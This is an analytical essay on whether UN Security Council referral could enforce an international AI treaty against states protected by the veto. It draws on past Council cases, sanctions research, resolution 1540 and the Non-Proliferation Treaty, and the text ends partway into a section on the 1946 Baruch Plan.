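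The premise would fail outright only if a developer based outside the permanent members trained models near the frontier in a data centre that no permanent member's companies own. South Korea looks like the nearest candidate, with five notable models in 2025 and its own chip industry, but it is still far behind. A treaty with a low compute threshold could have a similar effect much sooner. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars or more. Universities and small companies in dozens of countries could afford that, so an agreement with the same threshold would cover many developers whose governments have no veto.

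## What has happened when a permanent member was the accused?

The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on one of its permanent members. Resolutions against a permanent member have usually asked for far less than sanctions, and most have still failed. Three cases resemble complaints an AI agency might bring. In 1986 Nicaragua asked the Council to uphold a court judgment against the United States. In February 2022 the United States and Albania accused Russia of aggression against Ukraine, and that October Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

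### Nicaragua and the United States, 1986

On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by training, arming and financing the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. The judges reached most of these findings by twelve votes to three (*Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, 1986). They told the United States to stop and to pay reparations.

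The United States had boycotted the case since January 1985 because it denied that the Court had jurisdiction. The Court had already rejected that argument, relying partly on a declaration the United States had made in 1946.

On 17 October 1986 Nicaragua asked the Council for help under Article 94 of the UN Charter, which allows a state to do so when the other side ignores a judgment. The next day President Reagan signed a law authorising further aid to the contras. At a Council meeting on 22 October, India's ambassador said this was perhaps the first time a government had invoked Article 94, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1986). At the same meeting the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, said US policy had "in no way changed".

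Five Council members submitted a draft resolution that called for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment but threatened no penalty. On 28 October eleven members voted for it, including China, the Soviet Union and two American allies, Denmark and Australia. France, Britain and Thailand abstained. The United States vetoed the draft, as it had a similar one in July.

Walters repeated that the Court had no jurisdiction and called the draft one-sided, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986). He said it ignored Nicaragua's efforts to subvert its neighbours and left out the regional peace talks. Britain did not dispute the draft's legal basis but abstained because it thought Nicaragua had largely brought its troubles on itself. Thailand feared that relying on Article 94 would hinder the peace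 talks.

An AI treaty could address the American argument about jurisdiction by having each party explicitly accept the agency's authority in advance. It could do little about the British position, because a government can accept that a finding is legally sound and still decline to vote against an ally.

The duty to abstain did not help Nicaragua either, because it does not cover decisions under Article 94. Ghana's ambassador regretted the veto but twice acknowledged that it was lawful.

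Six days later the General Assembly voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance. In March 1988 Nicaragua filed its claim for reparations, and the United States again did not take part. Nicaragua dropped the case in September 1991, after a change of government, and the International Court of Justice removed it from its list without setting an amount.

### Russia and Ukraine, 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States and Albania circulated a draft resolution that day, and the Council voted on it the next day. The draft deplored Russia's aggression "in the strongest terms" and demanded that Russia stop its attack and withdraw its troops. More than eighty states sponsored it.

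Russia vetoed a draft resolution on ending the Ukraine crisis. Eleven members voted in favour, while China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*. Russia's ambassador called the draft anti-Ukrainian as well as anti-Russian. He also chaired the meeting on his own country's invasion, because Russia held the Council's presidency that month.

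Lederer and Peltz (2022) reported in *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution demanding end to Ukraine attack* that the United States and its supporters knew the resolution would fail and wanted the vote to highlight Moscow's isolation. Norway's ambassador said that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter". That wording suggests Norway did not expect the abstention rule to change the result.

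On 27 February 2022 the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for the first time in four decades. Russia could not veto the decision because it was procedural, and the United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2022) records that it passed despite Russia's negative vote. On 2 March the Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

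In September 2022 Russia vetoed another draft, which condemned the referendums it had organised in occupied parts of Ukraine. By February 2025 American policy had changed. That month the Council voted ten to none to adopt a US resolution that urged an end to the war but did not blame Russia. The United Nations' *UN / UKRAINE* lists France and Britain among the five members that abstained. Russia had vetoed an amendment, proposed by European members, that reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity.

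The government that led the case against Russia in 2022 had stopped pressing it by 2025, although the facts of the invasion had not changed. A complaint about an AI violation would face a similar risk if it depended on one powerful accuser. For example, China might drop a case against the United States in return for a trade agreement, or a new American president might lose interest in a case against China.

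### Russia's biological weapons complaint, 2022

Russia's complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an AI referral, because it accused a leading technological power of breaking a treaty on a dangerous technology. In March 2022 Russia said its forces had found evidence of American-funded military biological programmes in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied this. UN disarmament officials had long said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, according to The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry*.

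There were no inspectors to check the laboratories, so the convention's parties discussed the claims at a formal meeting in Geneva in September. The United States and Ukraine responded, but the meeting ended without a consensus. Russia then used Article VI, the convention's referral clause, which no state had successfully invoked before. Lederer (2022) reported that Russia sent Council members 310 pages containing its complaint and a draft resolution. The draft would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by the end of November.

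On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The draft needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto. The three negative votes are therefore not counted as vetoes.

The abstaining members mostly objected to the quality of the case, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022). Ireland saw no credible evidence. Norway studied the Russian documents and found mainly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. It also thought it wrong that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. Mexico doubted that any commission could do the work in 28 days. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how Article VI should work before the Council set a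 precedent.

Ghana said that a formal investigation should require "a compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to need an answer. This standard is a reasonable way to keep out frivolous complaints, but it is hard to meet under a treaty without inspectors, because a state that suspected a real weapons programme might need the investigation to get the evidence. At the meeting, India and Brazil called for a binding system of verification, which the convention still lacked.

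Russia, the accuser, and the United States, the accused, both voted, although they arguably had a duty to abstain. The draft would have failed even if both had abstained.

### What a failed vote reveals

| | Nicaragua | Ukraine | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | United States | Russia | United States and Ukraine |
| Evidence before the vote | A judgment by the UN's main court | An invasion in plain sight | The accuser's own documents |
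| What the draft asked for | Compliance with the judgment | An end to the attack and withdrawal | An investigation |
| Votes for, against and abstaining | 11, 1, 3 | 11, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 10 |
| What defeated it | American veto | Russian veto | Too few votes in favour |

All three resolutions failed, although one complaint was backed by a court judgment, another concerned a war that the whole world could see, and the third had little to support it. The result alone therefore did not show which complaints were sound. The vote counts were more informative, since eleven members supported each of the two well-founded complaints and only two supported the third. But votes also reflect alliances and diplomatic tactics, as Britain's abstention in 1986 shows.

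A vote count would be even harder to interpret if the accusation concerned AI. Most governments could see for themselves that Russian troops had entered Ukraine, but few could judge whether an American or Chinese company had trained a model beyond an agreed limit. If eight members abstained, some might doubt the evidence while others might want to avoid a quarrel with Washington or Beijing.

An agency with inspectors would improve on the biological weapons case because it could supply independent evidence before the Council met. Members that abstained in 2022 for lack of evidence would have less reason to do so, and a well-documented complaint might win the nine votes it needed. The accused state would then have to veto it, as in October 1986, whereas the November 2022 complaint failed for lack of votes. Having to use the veto would embarrass the accused more but still leave the Council unable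 to act.

Inspections would also help a state that had done nothing wrong. The failed vote on biological weapons did not satisfy the United States' accusers. Russia said afterwards that it still had questions, and China complained that some had gone unanswered. If the United States vetoed an investigation into one of its AI companies, other governments might suspect a violation even if none had occurred. A credible report from the agency could clear the company without a Council decision.

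### Cases that never reached a vote

China is not the accused in any of these three cases. Since the People's Republic took China's seat in 1971, no draft resolution accusing it seems to have reached a vote in the Council, though other governments may still have had complaints.

In *The Hidden Veto*, an essay for the campaign group Global Policy Forum, Nahory (2004) argues that permanent members keep subjects off the agenda by privately telling others that they would block any action. The essay's examples include Tibet and Xinjiang for China, Chechnya for Russia, Northern Ireland for Britain and the Vietnam War for the United States. Elected members soon learn which subjects are too damaging for them to raise and stop raising them, which Nahory calls a "double hidden veto".

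The essay recounts how Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador when the Netherlands sat on the Council in 1999 and 2000, mentioned Chechnya during a debate on another subject. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, interrupted and made clear that Russia would block further discussion of it. The Council's president ruled van Walsum out of order, and according to Nahory the matter never came up again.

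A permanent member can also change a resolution without stopping it. In 2004 France proposed a text on children in armed conflict, based on a UN report that listed Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Russia and Britain objected to the term "armed conflicts" for those places. UN officials changed the term to "situations of concern", and the Council then adopted the resolution unanimously. This influence would not appear in a count of vetoes, because neither country cast a veto.

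The essay is a polemic for abolishing the veto, and it probably overstates how much the veto explains the Council's inaction. Nine members could still have forced a meeting on Chechnya. Some of the cases the Council did not take up may have lacked nine supporters for other reasons, such as trade with the state concerned or fear of losing its help elsewhere. But an expected veto would still have discouraged potential supporters, because governments are less likely to risk a quarrel over a discussion that cannot lead to a decision.

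Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) calls the same practice the "pocket veto" and explains that nobody can count how often it happens, because a draft resolution usually leaves a written record only if a member circulates it as an official document, and members seldom do that unless they expect the draft to pass. People sometimes remember explicit veto threats, but implicit ones are harder to establish. The report suggests that a research institute could regularly interview Council members and record such threats.

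The official count is therefore a minimum. Security Council Report puts it at 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments between the UN's founding and the end of 2025. Russia and the Soviet Union cast 155 of them, the United States 94 and China 21, including one by the government in Taipei. China's veto may have protected it as much as Russia's has despite the lower number, because a permanent member that could deter every complaint would never need to vote against one.

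Changes in the number of vetoes are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nahory found only 17 vetoes between January 1990 and March 2004, about one a year, compared with more than four a year during the Cold War. Nahory attributes the drop to pressure moving into private consultations, which leave no record. Security Council Report puts more weight on American dominance and unusually good relations among the permanent members in the 1990s. Both may be partly right, but we can't tell from the number of vetoes how much each contributed.

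The cases that reach a vote are also unrepresentative. The sponsors of the Ukraine draft wanted a public vote even though they knew they would lose it. In October, Nicaragua repeated much the same request that the United States had vetoed in July, so it too must have expected defeat. Governments that prefer a quiet settlement, or that depend on the accused for trade or protection, are less likely to bring a case. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often an expected veto has protected a permanent member.

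The veto could affect an AI case well before it reached the Security Council. Members of the agency's board might ask for softer wording in a report on an American company, or delay a finding of non-compliance, if they thought the Council could not act on it. China and the United States could also agree not to raise each other's violations. Nahory describes an apparent bargain of this kind in 1999, in which Russia refrained from vetoing a resolution on Iraq and the United States stopped pressing the issue of Chechnya. The evidence for that deal is thin, but China and the United States would have an obvious reason to make a similar one if each had an AI violation to hide.

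### Did the vetoes carry a cost?

The United States faced few consequences for its 1986 vetoes. It lost a vote in the General Assembly, and Nicaragua called it an outlaw, but it paid no reparations under the judgment. In December 1989, after invading Panama, it vetoed another resolution about its own conduct, as did Britain and France.

Russia has faced much heavier consequences since 2022. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted sales of advanced technology to Russia. Taiwan and South Korea, the main makers of AI chips, joined the export controls. None of these governments needed permission from the Security Council. The General Assembly also recommended a register of the damage that Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe set one up in May 2023.

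However, these measures punished Russia for the invasion, and it would have faced most of them even if it had abstained on 25 February. The veto itself led to an embarrassing vote and some further debate, and gave other states a reason to press for reform. In April 2022 the General Assembly decided to hold a debate after almost every veto, and more governments have since called for members to observe the duty to abstain.

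The sanctions show that a coalition can impose serious economic penalties over a permanent member's objection. But China and India did not join, and Russia was still fighting when the Council adopted the American resolution three years later. Russia's economy is also far smaller than that of the United States or China, so a coalition against either of them would have to accept much larger losses of its own. Governments imposed the sanctions in response to a large war in Europe, and they might not accept similar losses in response to a company using more computing power than a treaty allowed.

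The larger permanent members have not used the veto less over time, which suggests that it does not seriously damage their reputations. Between 2015 and 2024 permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts, more than in the previous twenty-five years together, and in 2024 they blocked seven drafts, the most in any year since 1986. Britain and France have not cast a veto since the vote on Panama. Concern for their reputations could explain this, but they may also find restraint easier because the United States often opposes the same resolutions and can veto them alone.

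## Would referral still restrain smaller states and non-state actors?

The veto protects only five of the UN's 193 members. The main reply to the objection is therefore that referral might still work against the other 188 states, and against criminals and armed groups, even if it never worked against the United States or China. As open-weight models spread and training gets cheaper, more of these states and groups will be able to do what an AI agreement forbids. The United States and China would both have reason to stop them, since neither gains from a dangerous AI project in a third country.

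The Security Council has often sanctioned smaller states and non-state actors. In *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, Biersteker (2015) counts 23 situations in which it imposed sanctions between 1991 and 2014. Governments and regional organisations also use these binding sanctions to justify their own measures, according to Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*. A referral could therefore lead to more pressure than the Council itself ordered.

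North Korea and Iran are the closest tests of whether referral would restrain smaller states. The IAEA reported both to the Council, neither has a veto, and for years all five permanent members voted for sanctions on them. North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, but the sanctions that hurt it most came from outside the UN.

### North Korea

The IAEA's Board first reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, after the country refused an inspection. The Council imposed no sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The first sanctions banned trade in arms, weapons technology and luxury goods, froze assets and restricted travel. By the end of 2017 the Council had adopted ten sanctions resolutions. In 2009 it also created a Panel of Experts, eight people appointed by the UN Secretary-General to help the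 sanctions committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017 and began testing intercontinental missiles. In December 2017 the Council unanimously promised further measures if it launched another. The United States counted 23 North Korean ballistic missile launches in the first five months of 2022, including six of intercontinental missiles, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022). In May the United States proposed tougher sanctions. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. This was the Council's first split over punishing North Korea since 2006, according to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022).

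China's ambassador argued that ten rounds of sanctions had not solved the problem and that the United States had failed to reward North Korea's conciliatory steps in 2018. The American ambassador accused China and Russia of choosing to "shield a proliferator". Whatever their motives, the two countries could still veto the measures that the Council had promised in 2017. An AI resolution that threatened future penalties in the same general terms would have the same weakness.

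North Korea had become a protected state, meaning a state without a veto that a permanent member shields. In March 2024 Russia went further and vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts. Thirteen members supported the renewal and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia said the Panel spread biased information and served Western interests. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the Panel had begun to report Russia's own violations, and South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Several members accused Russia of buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine.

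The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date. Russia could end the monitoring by itself, but repealing the sanctions would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do some of the Panel's work. Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026) reproduces the governments' account of the team's purpose. The team uses information from those governments and public sources. Before publishing its latest report, it warned 35 countries of its findings and invited them to respond.

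That report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), shows how poorly one of the toughest sanctions has worked. In 2017 the Council forbade every UN member to let North Koreans earn money on its territory, and it gave governments until 2019 to send existing workers home. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans still work abroad and that they brought their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It places roughly 98% of them in China and Russia, which both voted for the ban. According to the report, Russia's government created a student visa scheme to disguise some of the workers.

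AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a rights group's finding that banned coal and mineral exports have also rebounded, through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. The rebound implies that the ban had reduced the trade. It does not prove that losing the Panel caused the recovery, because Russia was also growing closer to North Korea at the time.

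The monitoring team shows that a coalition can keep collecting evidence after a veto, and governments have acted on some of that evidence. In October 2026 the team's members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean cyber activities and workers abroad. North Korea replied that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A similar coalition could track the chips and data centres of an AI violator. Like the monitoring team, it would struggle if most of the evasion took place in two large countries that had stopped cooperating.

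### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in the majority. The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006, more than ten months after the referral and more than four years after the revelation.

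The first sanctions restricted trade in sensitive nuclear goods and froze the assets of people and companies connected with Iran's programme. Later resolutions added an arms embargo, travel bans and a ban on refuelling suspect ships. Russia and China voted for all of them. Meanwhile, Iran increased its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about nineteen thousand.

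In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. This is the best evidence that referral can lead to restraint, but it is unclear how much the Council contributed. Since 2012 the United States and the European Union had imposed far broader sanctions, which Biersteker describes as close to a complete embargo. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2016) notes that some of the financial measures had no clear basis in UN decisions. It adds that if the broader sanctions helped bring about the deal, the Council might have good reason to make such measures mandatory in future.

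The UN sanctions probably still helped by making the broader ones easier to defend. Council resolutions often tell states to "exercise vigilance", and Biersteker explains that many governments read this as encouragement to go beyond what the resolution requires. *The EU's Use of 'Targeted' Sanctions* (Portela, 2014) compares EU measures that supplemented UN sanctions, on Iran and North Korea, with EU measures that had no UN mandate, against Myanmar and Zimbabwe. It lists UN backing and the support of regional powers among the factors that affect how well sanctions work.

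A resolution could give the states that supply AI chips the same kind of cover. The Dutch and Japanese governments might find it easier to stop sales to a violator if the Council had ordered restrictions, even narrow ones, because their companies could not then complain that the government was acting arbitrarily or as a favour to Washington.

The 2015 deal also depended on the permanent members after Iran signed it. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, as Wasil and colleagues point out, but reduced its compliance as the American sanctions intensified. UN sanctions returned in 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. When the IAEA's Board reported Iran again in September 2026, Russia and China voted against the move, although both had supported the referral twenty years earlier.

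### How often do UN sanctions work?

The most thorough evidence comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials. Its researchers divided 23 UN sanctions regimes into 63 episodes, starting a new episode when the Council changed the sanctions or their main purpose. The sanctions on North Korea up to 2014, for example, count as three episodes. They recorded 290 variables for each episode. These include the number of months between the Council's first notice of a situation and its first sanctions, and whether a permanent member was directly involved (Targeted Sanctions Consortium, 2019, database codebook).

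They also judged each episode against three separate aims. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour. They can constrain it by raising its costs or denying it money and materials, even if it never gives in. They can also signal to the target and others that it has broken an international norm. Biersteker, who co-directed the project, gives the overall results and a rating for each episode.

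| Aim | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective | The seven episodes on Iran and North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 mixed, 6 ineffective |
| Constrain | 27% | 17% | 56% | 3 mixed, 4 ineffective |
| Signal | 27% | 30% | 43% | 7 mixed |

UN sanctions forced a change of behaviour in only one case in ten. They did worst in the nuclear field, whose procedure an AI agency would copy. None of the seven nuclear episodes counts as effective by any of the three measures. However, the ratings predate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the Iran sanctions might be rated higher today. The ratings also predate the harshest sanctions on North Korea. According to the Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*, the researchers completed the quantitative data in 2013 and planned an update for 2025 and 2026.

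The figures could overstate the effect of UN sanctions, because some of it may be due to other measures used at the same time. Negotiations accompanied UN sanctions in 97% of episodes, regional organisations imposed their own sanctions in 77%, and individual states did so in 63%.

A better reason to think the figures too pessimistic is that the Council tends to impose sanctions in the most stubborn cases, and a government that gives in to the threat of sanctions never enters the database. In *How and when do sanctions work?*, a review of the research, Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that threats work better than sanctions. If a small state abandoned a forbidden training run because it feared a referral, the Council would have restrained it without a vote. Nobody can count such cases, or the complaints that governments drop because they expect a veto.

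Some of the conditions that Biersteker and van Bergeijk associate with successful sanctions would be present in an AI case. Sanctions on all or part of an economy succeed almost half the time when the target's trade with the states imposing them exceeds a tenth of its economy, compared with a third of the time overall. North Korea traded little with its opponents, but a small state with a large AI industry would depend on imported chips and probably on foreign customers. Narrow demands also work better than vague ones. Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing after years of sanctions. A demand to shut down a particular data centre would be similarly narrow.

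About 40% of the cases in which sanctions changed a target's behaviour came in the first year, before the target had time to adjust. But a government that planned to break an AI agreement could adjust beforehand by stockpiling chips, and the chips already in its data centres would keep working after sales stopped. Sanctions would therefore limit its next project more than the one that caused the complaint.

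The effect of referral would also depend on the state's motive. Governments that think their survival is at stake will endure severe hardship, and North Korea's leaders plainly see nuclear weapons as necessary to theirs. A state that wanted a stronger model for commercial reasons would give way more easily. If it believed that advanced AI would decide its security, North Korea's record would be a better guide to how it would respond.

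### Laws that every state must pass

The Council can act before a state breaks the rules. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted resolution 1373, which obliges all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. In April 2004 it imposed similar obligations concerning weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540, shortly after it became public that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

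Resolution 1540 forbids states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, track and guard dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. The Security Council passed both resolutions unanimously under Chapter VII. They name no particular country and have no end date, and some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were making law for the whole world.

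An AI equivalent of resolution 1540 could require every state to make it a crime to steal an advanced model or knowingly supply computing power to a terrorist group. It could also require governments to license the largest training runs and set security standards for companies that hold dangerous models. Cloud companies might have to check who rents large numbers of chips and report suspicious customers. Poorer states would need help complying, as they did with resolution 1540, whose committee matches requests for assistance with offers.

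The record on resolution 1540 is encouraging on legislation, but its practical results are much less clear. More than 180 states have sent the committee at least one report, and many have passed new laws since 2004. The committee's reviews have also found persistent gaps, particularly in controls on biological materials. The committee relies heavily on governments' own reports and mainly records which measures exist. It does not use these records to judge compliance, and it cannot penalise a state that ignores its duties. No one knows how many thefts or illegal sales the resolution has prevented.

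The sanctions on al-Qaida and the Taliban provide firmer evidence. Biersteker rates them as first ineffective and then mixed at constraining their targets before the September 2001 attacks, and as effective in both later episodes. After 2001, al-Qaida could hardly move money across borders through ordinary banks. Few governments wanted to defend the group, and banks had strong reasons to comply. Cloud companies might be as cautious if they could lose access to the American market over a mistake.

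These measures work only where the government wants to enforce them. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan in February 2004, and although Khan spent the next five years under house arrest, the Council did not penalise Pakistan. It is easier to persuade a government to act against a smuggler than against one of its most valuable companies. Resolution 1540 also defines a non-state actor as one that acts without a state's lawful authority. If an AI resolution copied this definition, it would not cover a company that broke an international limit with its government's permission. The United States and China could vote for such a resolution, pass the required laws and still decide for themselves how strictly to apply those laws to OpenAI or Alibaba.

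The Council is not close to adopting one either. In September 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* found that the permanent members did not agree enough to create even a new subsidiary body on AI. It recommends adapting the existing ones, for example by having the Council's expert panels look for violations that involve new technology. Given the votes on the North Korea and Iran panels, expert panels are an unreliable way to monitor anything that Russia or China would prefer to keep hidden.

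### Three possible violators

The chance of Council action would vary greatly with the target, and so would the chance of its coming soon enough to matter.

| Accused | Would the Council act? | Could it act in time? |
|---|---|---|
| A small state with no powerful friend | Probably, if the evidence were clear | Against a long programme, perhaps; against one training run, probably not |
| A protected state that hosts a permanent member's companies | Very unlikely | No, though the permanent member might stop the work itself |
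| A criminal group using an open-weight model | Likely, though mainly through general rules | Only if those rules were already in force |

Referral is most likely to work against a small state without a protector. No permanent member would have much reason to defend it, and both the United States and China might want to punish it as a warning to others. The Council would still have to decide that training a model threatened the peace, a question that the NYU Center on International Cooperation regards as undeveloped. The Council can act quickly when its members are alarmed, as it did after the North Korean test and the attacks of September 2001, but in both cases it was responding to something that had already happened. A large training run may take only a few months, less time than passed between Iran's referral and the first sanctions. Once the model was trained, its developers could copy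 it to another country in a day.

Sanctions could still hold back the state's later work. The world's AI computing capacity is growing so fast that a country unable to buy new chips would soon fall behind. A Council order would also make it harder for the state to buy chips through its neighbours.

Hardly any states fit this description, though. South Korea and Canada, the only states without a veto that released notable models in 2025, are both American allies. A country usually needs foreign chips, money and expertise to build a serious AI industry, and it tends to gain a powerful ally along with them. The states most able to commit a grave violation are therefore among the most likely to have protection. That could change if the limit were low enough for many more countries to violate it, but their violations would usually be less dangerous.

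A permanent member could use its veto to protect a smaller state. For example, an American company might train a model beyond the agreed limit at a data centre in the Gulf. The host has no veto, but sanctions would damage an American company and an American partner, so Washington would have two reasons to block them. China could do the same for a government in South-East Asia that hosted a Chinese company. Permanent members already use their vetoes on behalf of others. When the United States criticised Russia over the North Korea panel in 2024, Russia's ambassador retorted that the United States had used its own veto four times in five months to protect Israel.

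The same ties let the protector respond to a violation itself. Washington could order the company to stop, or threaten to withhold licences for its next shipment of chips, far sooner than the Council could agree on a response. A referral might add some pressure by making the violation public, but whether the training stopped would still depend on what the American government wanted.

A state can also gain a permanent member's protection after an agreement is in force. Russia voted for every sanctions resolution on North Korea through 2017, then began protecting the country once Russia needed ammunition. A small state that had no protector when it signed an AI treaty might later win one by offering cheap electricity for data centres or a place to train models in secret.

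A criminal group would have few defenders in the Council unless some government was sheltering or secretly employing it. Members could put it on a sanctions list within weeks. But the Council needs to know whom to list, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation warns that AI makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an attack. Sanctions might also deny the group little that it needs. In Angola, sanctions weakened the UNITA rebels by restricting the diamond sales and weapons supplies they depended on. By contrast, a gang that has already downloaded a capable model can run it on ordinary rented or stolen computers, and the Council cannot recall the copy.

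Rules on companies that rent out computing power would help if states adopted them before an attack, but they would do less against a model small enough to run on a few machines. The surest way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is to prevent its developer from publishing it. The best open-weight models come from China, so a Council decision to block publication against the developer's wishes would need China's consent.

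### Would other states accept unequal enforcement?

If referral restrained a few small states while the two leading developers remained free to ignore it, other governments might refuse to join the agreement, or join and do little to enforce it. Many already suspect that AI rules will favour the rich. At a Council debate on AI in September 2025, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind, the Stimson Center reported.

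The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample to this objection, because it shows that a blatantly unequal agreement can survive. It has been in force since 1970, even though it exempts the five permanent members from its ban on nuclear weapons. Almost every country has joined, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

But the weaker parties received something in return. The nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology and, according to Sahoo and colleagues, committed "in principle" to disarm. Many non-nuclear states also have American protection, and nearly all are safer if their neighbours have no bomb. Still, non-nuclear states have grown impatient. The treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement, and dozens of governments have joined a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

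An AI agreement could offer access to safe models and computing power, and small states would gain if their neighbours could not build dangerous systems. But countries would give up more than they do by forgoing nuclear weapons. A country can prosper without nuclear weapons, and most do, whereas a limit on advanced AI might hold back its medicine, industry and science. Governments would probably accept a high limit that hardly affected them, but they would be much less willing to accept one low enough to restrict their own companies.

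The inequality would also differ from that in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the five recognized nuclear powers do not break by having nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would presumably set the same limit for everyone, and the veto would make only its enforcement unequal. That might persuade more states to sign at the start. If the United States or China then exceeded the limit and vetoed the response, every other party would see that it was bound by a rule the violator could ignore.

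Governments that feel cheated can weaken a treaty without leaving it, by inspecting cargo less carefully or overlooking a data centre that brings in tax revenue. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium found that sanctions had harmed the Council's legitimacy and authority in 39% of episodes. The Council relies on national governments to carry out its orders, so resentment over an unpunished violation in the United States or China could make it harder to stop a later one in a smaller state.

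## Would removing the veto solve the problem?

Removing the veto would probably not be enough to make the United States or China keep to an AI agreement. The Security Council could then lawfully order sanctions against either country, but its members would still have to be willing to confront a nuclear-armed state that many of them trade with or rely on for protection. Some writers therefore see the veto as a symptom of how dangerous it is to coerce a great power, a danger they think would remain under any voting rule. This argument is convincing about war, but less so about investigations, sanctions and other measures short of war, which the veto also blocks.

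### Why the great powers wanted a veto

In 1945 American officials understood that a veto would paralyse the Council in the most serious disputes, those between the great powers. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, cites the historian Ruth Russell on their long search for a voting formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. Every version failed because the administration would not let the Council send American forces into an unknown future war without American consent. Officials also doubted that Congress would give so much authority to a new and untested organisation.

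The Soviet Union had another reason to want a veto, since it could expect to lose most votes. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, most members of the General Assembly were politically closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

The American reason for the veto, which concerned soldiers, explains why Washington wanted to be able to block a war, but not why a permanent member should be able to block an investigation or a ban on selling chips. In their joint statement at San Francisco, the great powers justified the broader veto by claiming that an investigation might start a chain of events ending in enforcement. If so, a veto over the last step is of little use without a veto over the earlier ones. But the Council often stops partway, which makes the case for a veto over the earlier steps much weaker.

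### A plan to remove the veto for atomic energy

Less than a year after signing the Charter, the United States proposed giving up the veto in one field, atomic energy. It was then the only country with atomic bombs, and its scientists expected others to build them soon. In December 1945 the United States agreed with Britain and the Soviet Union to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created the following month.

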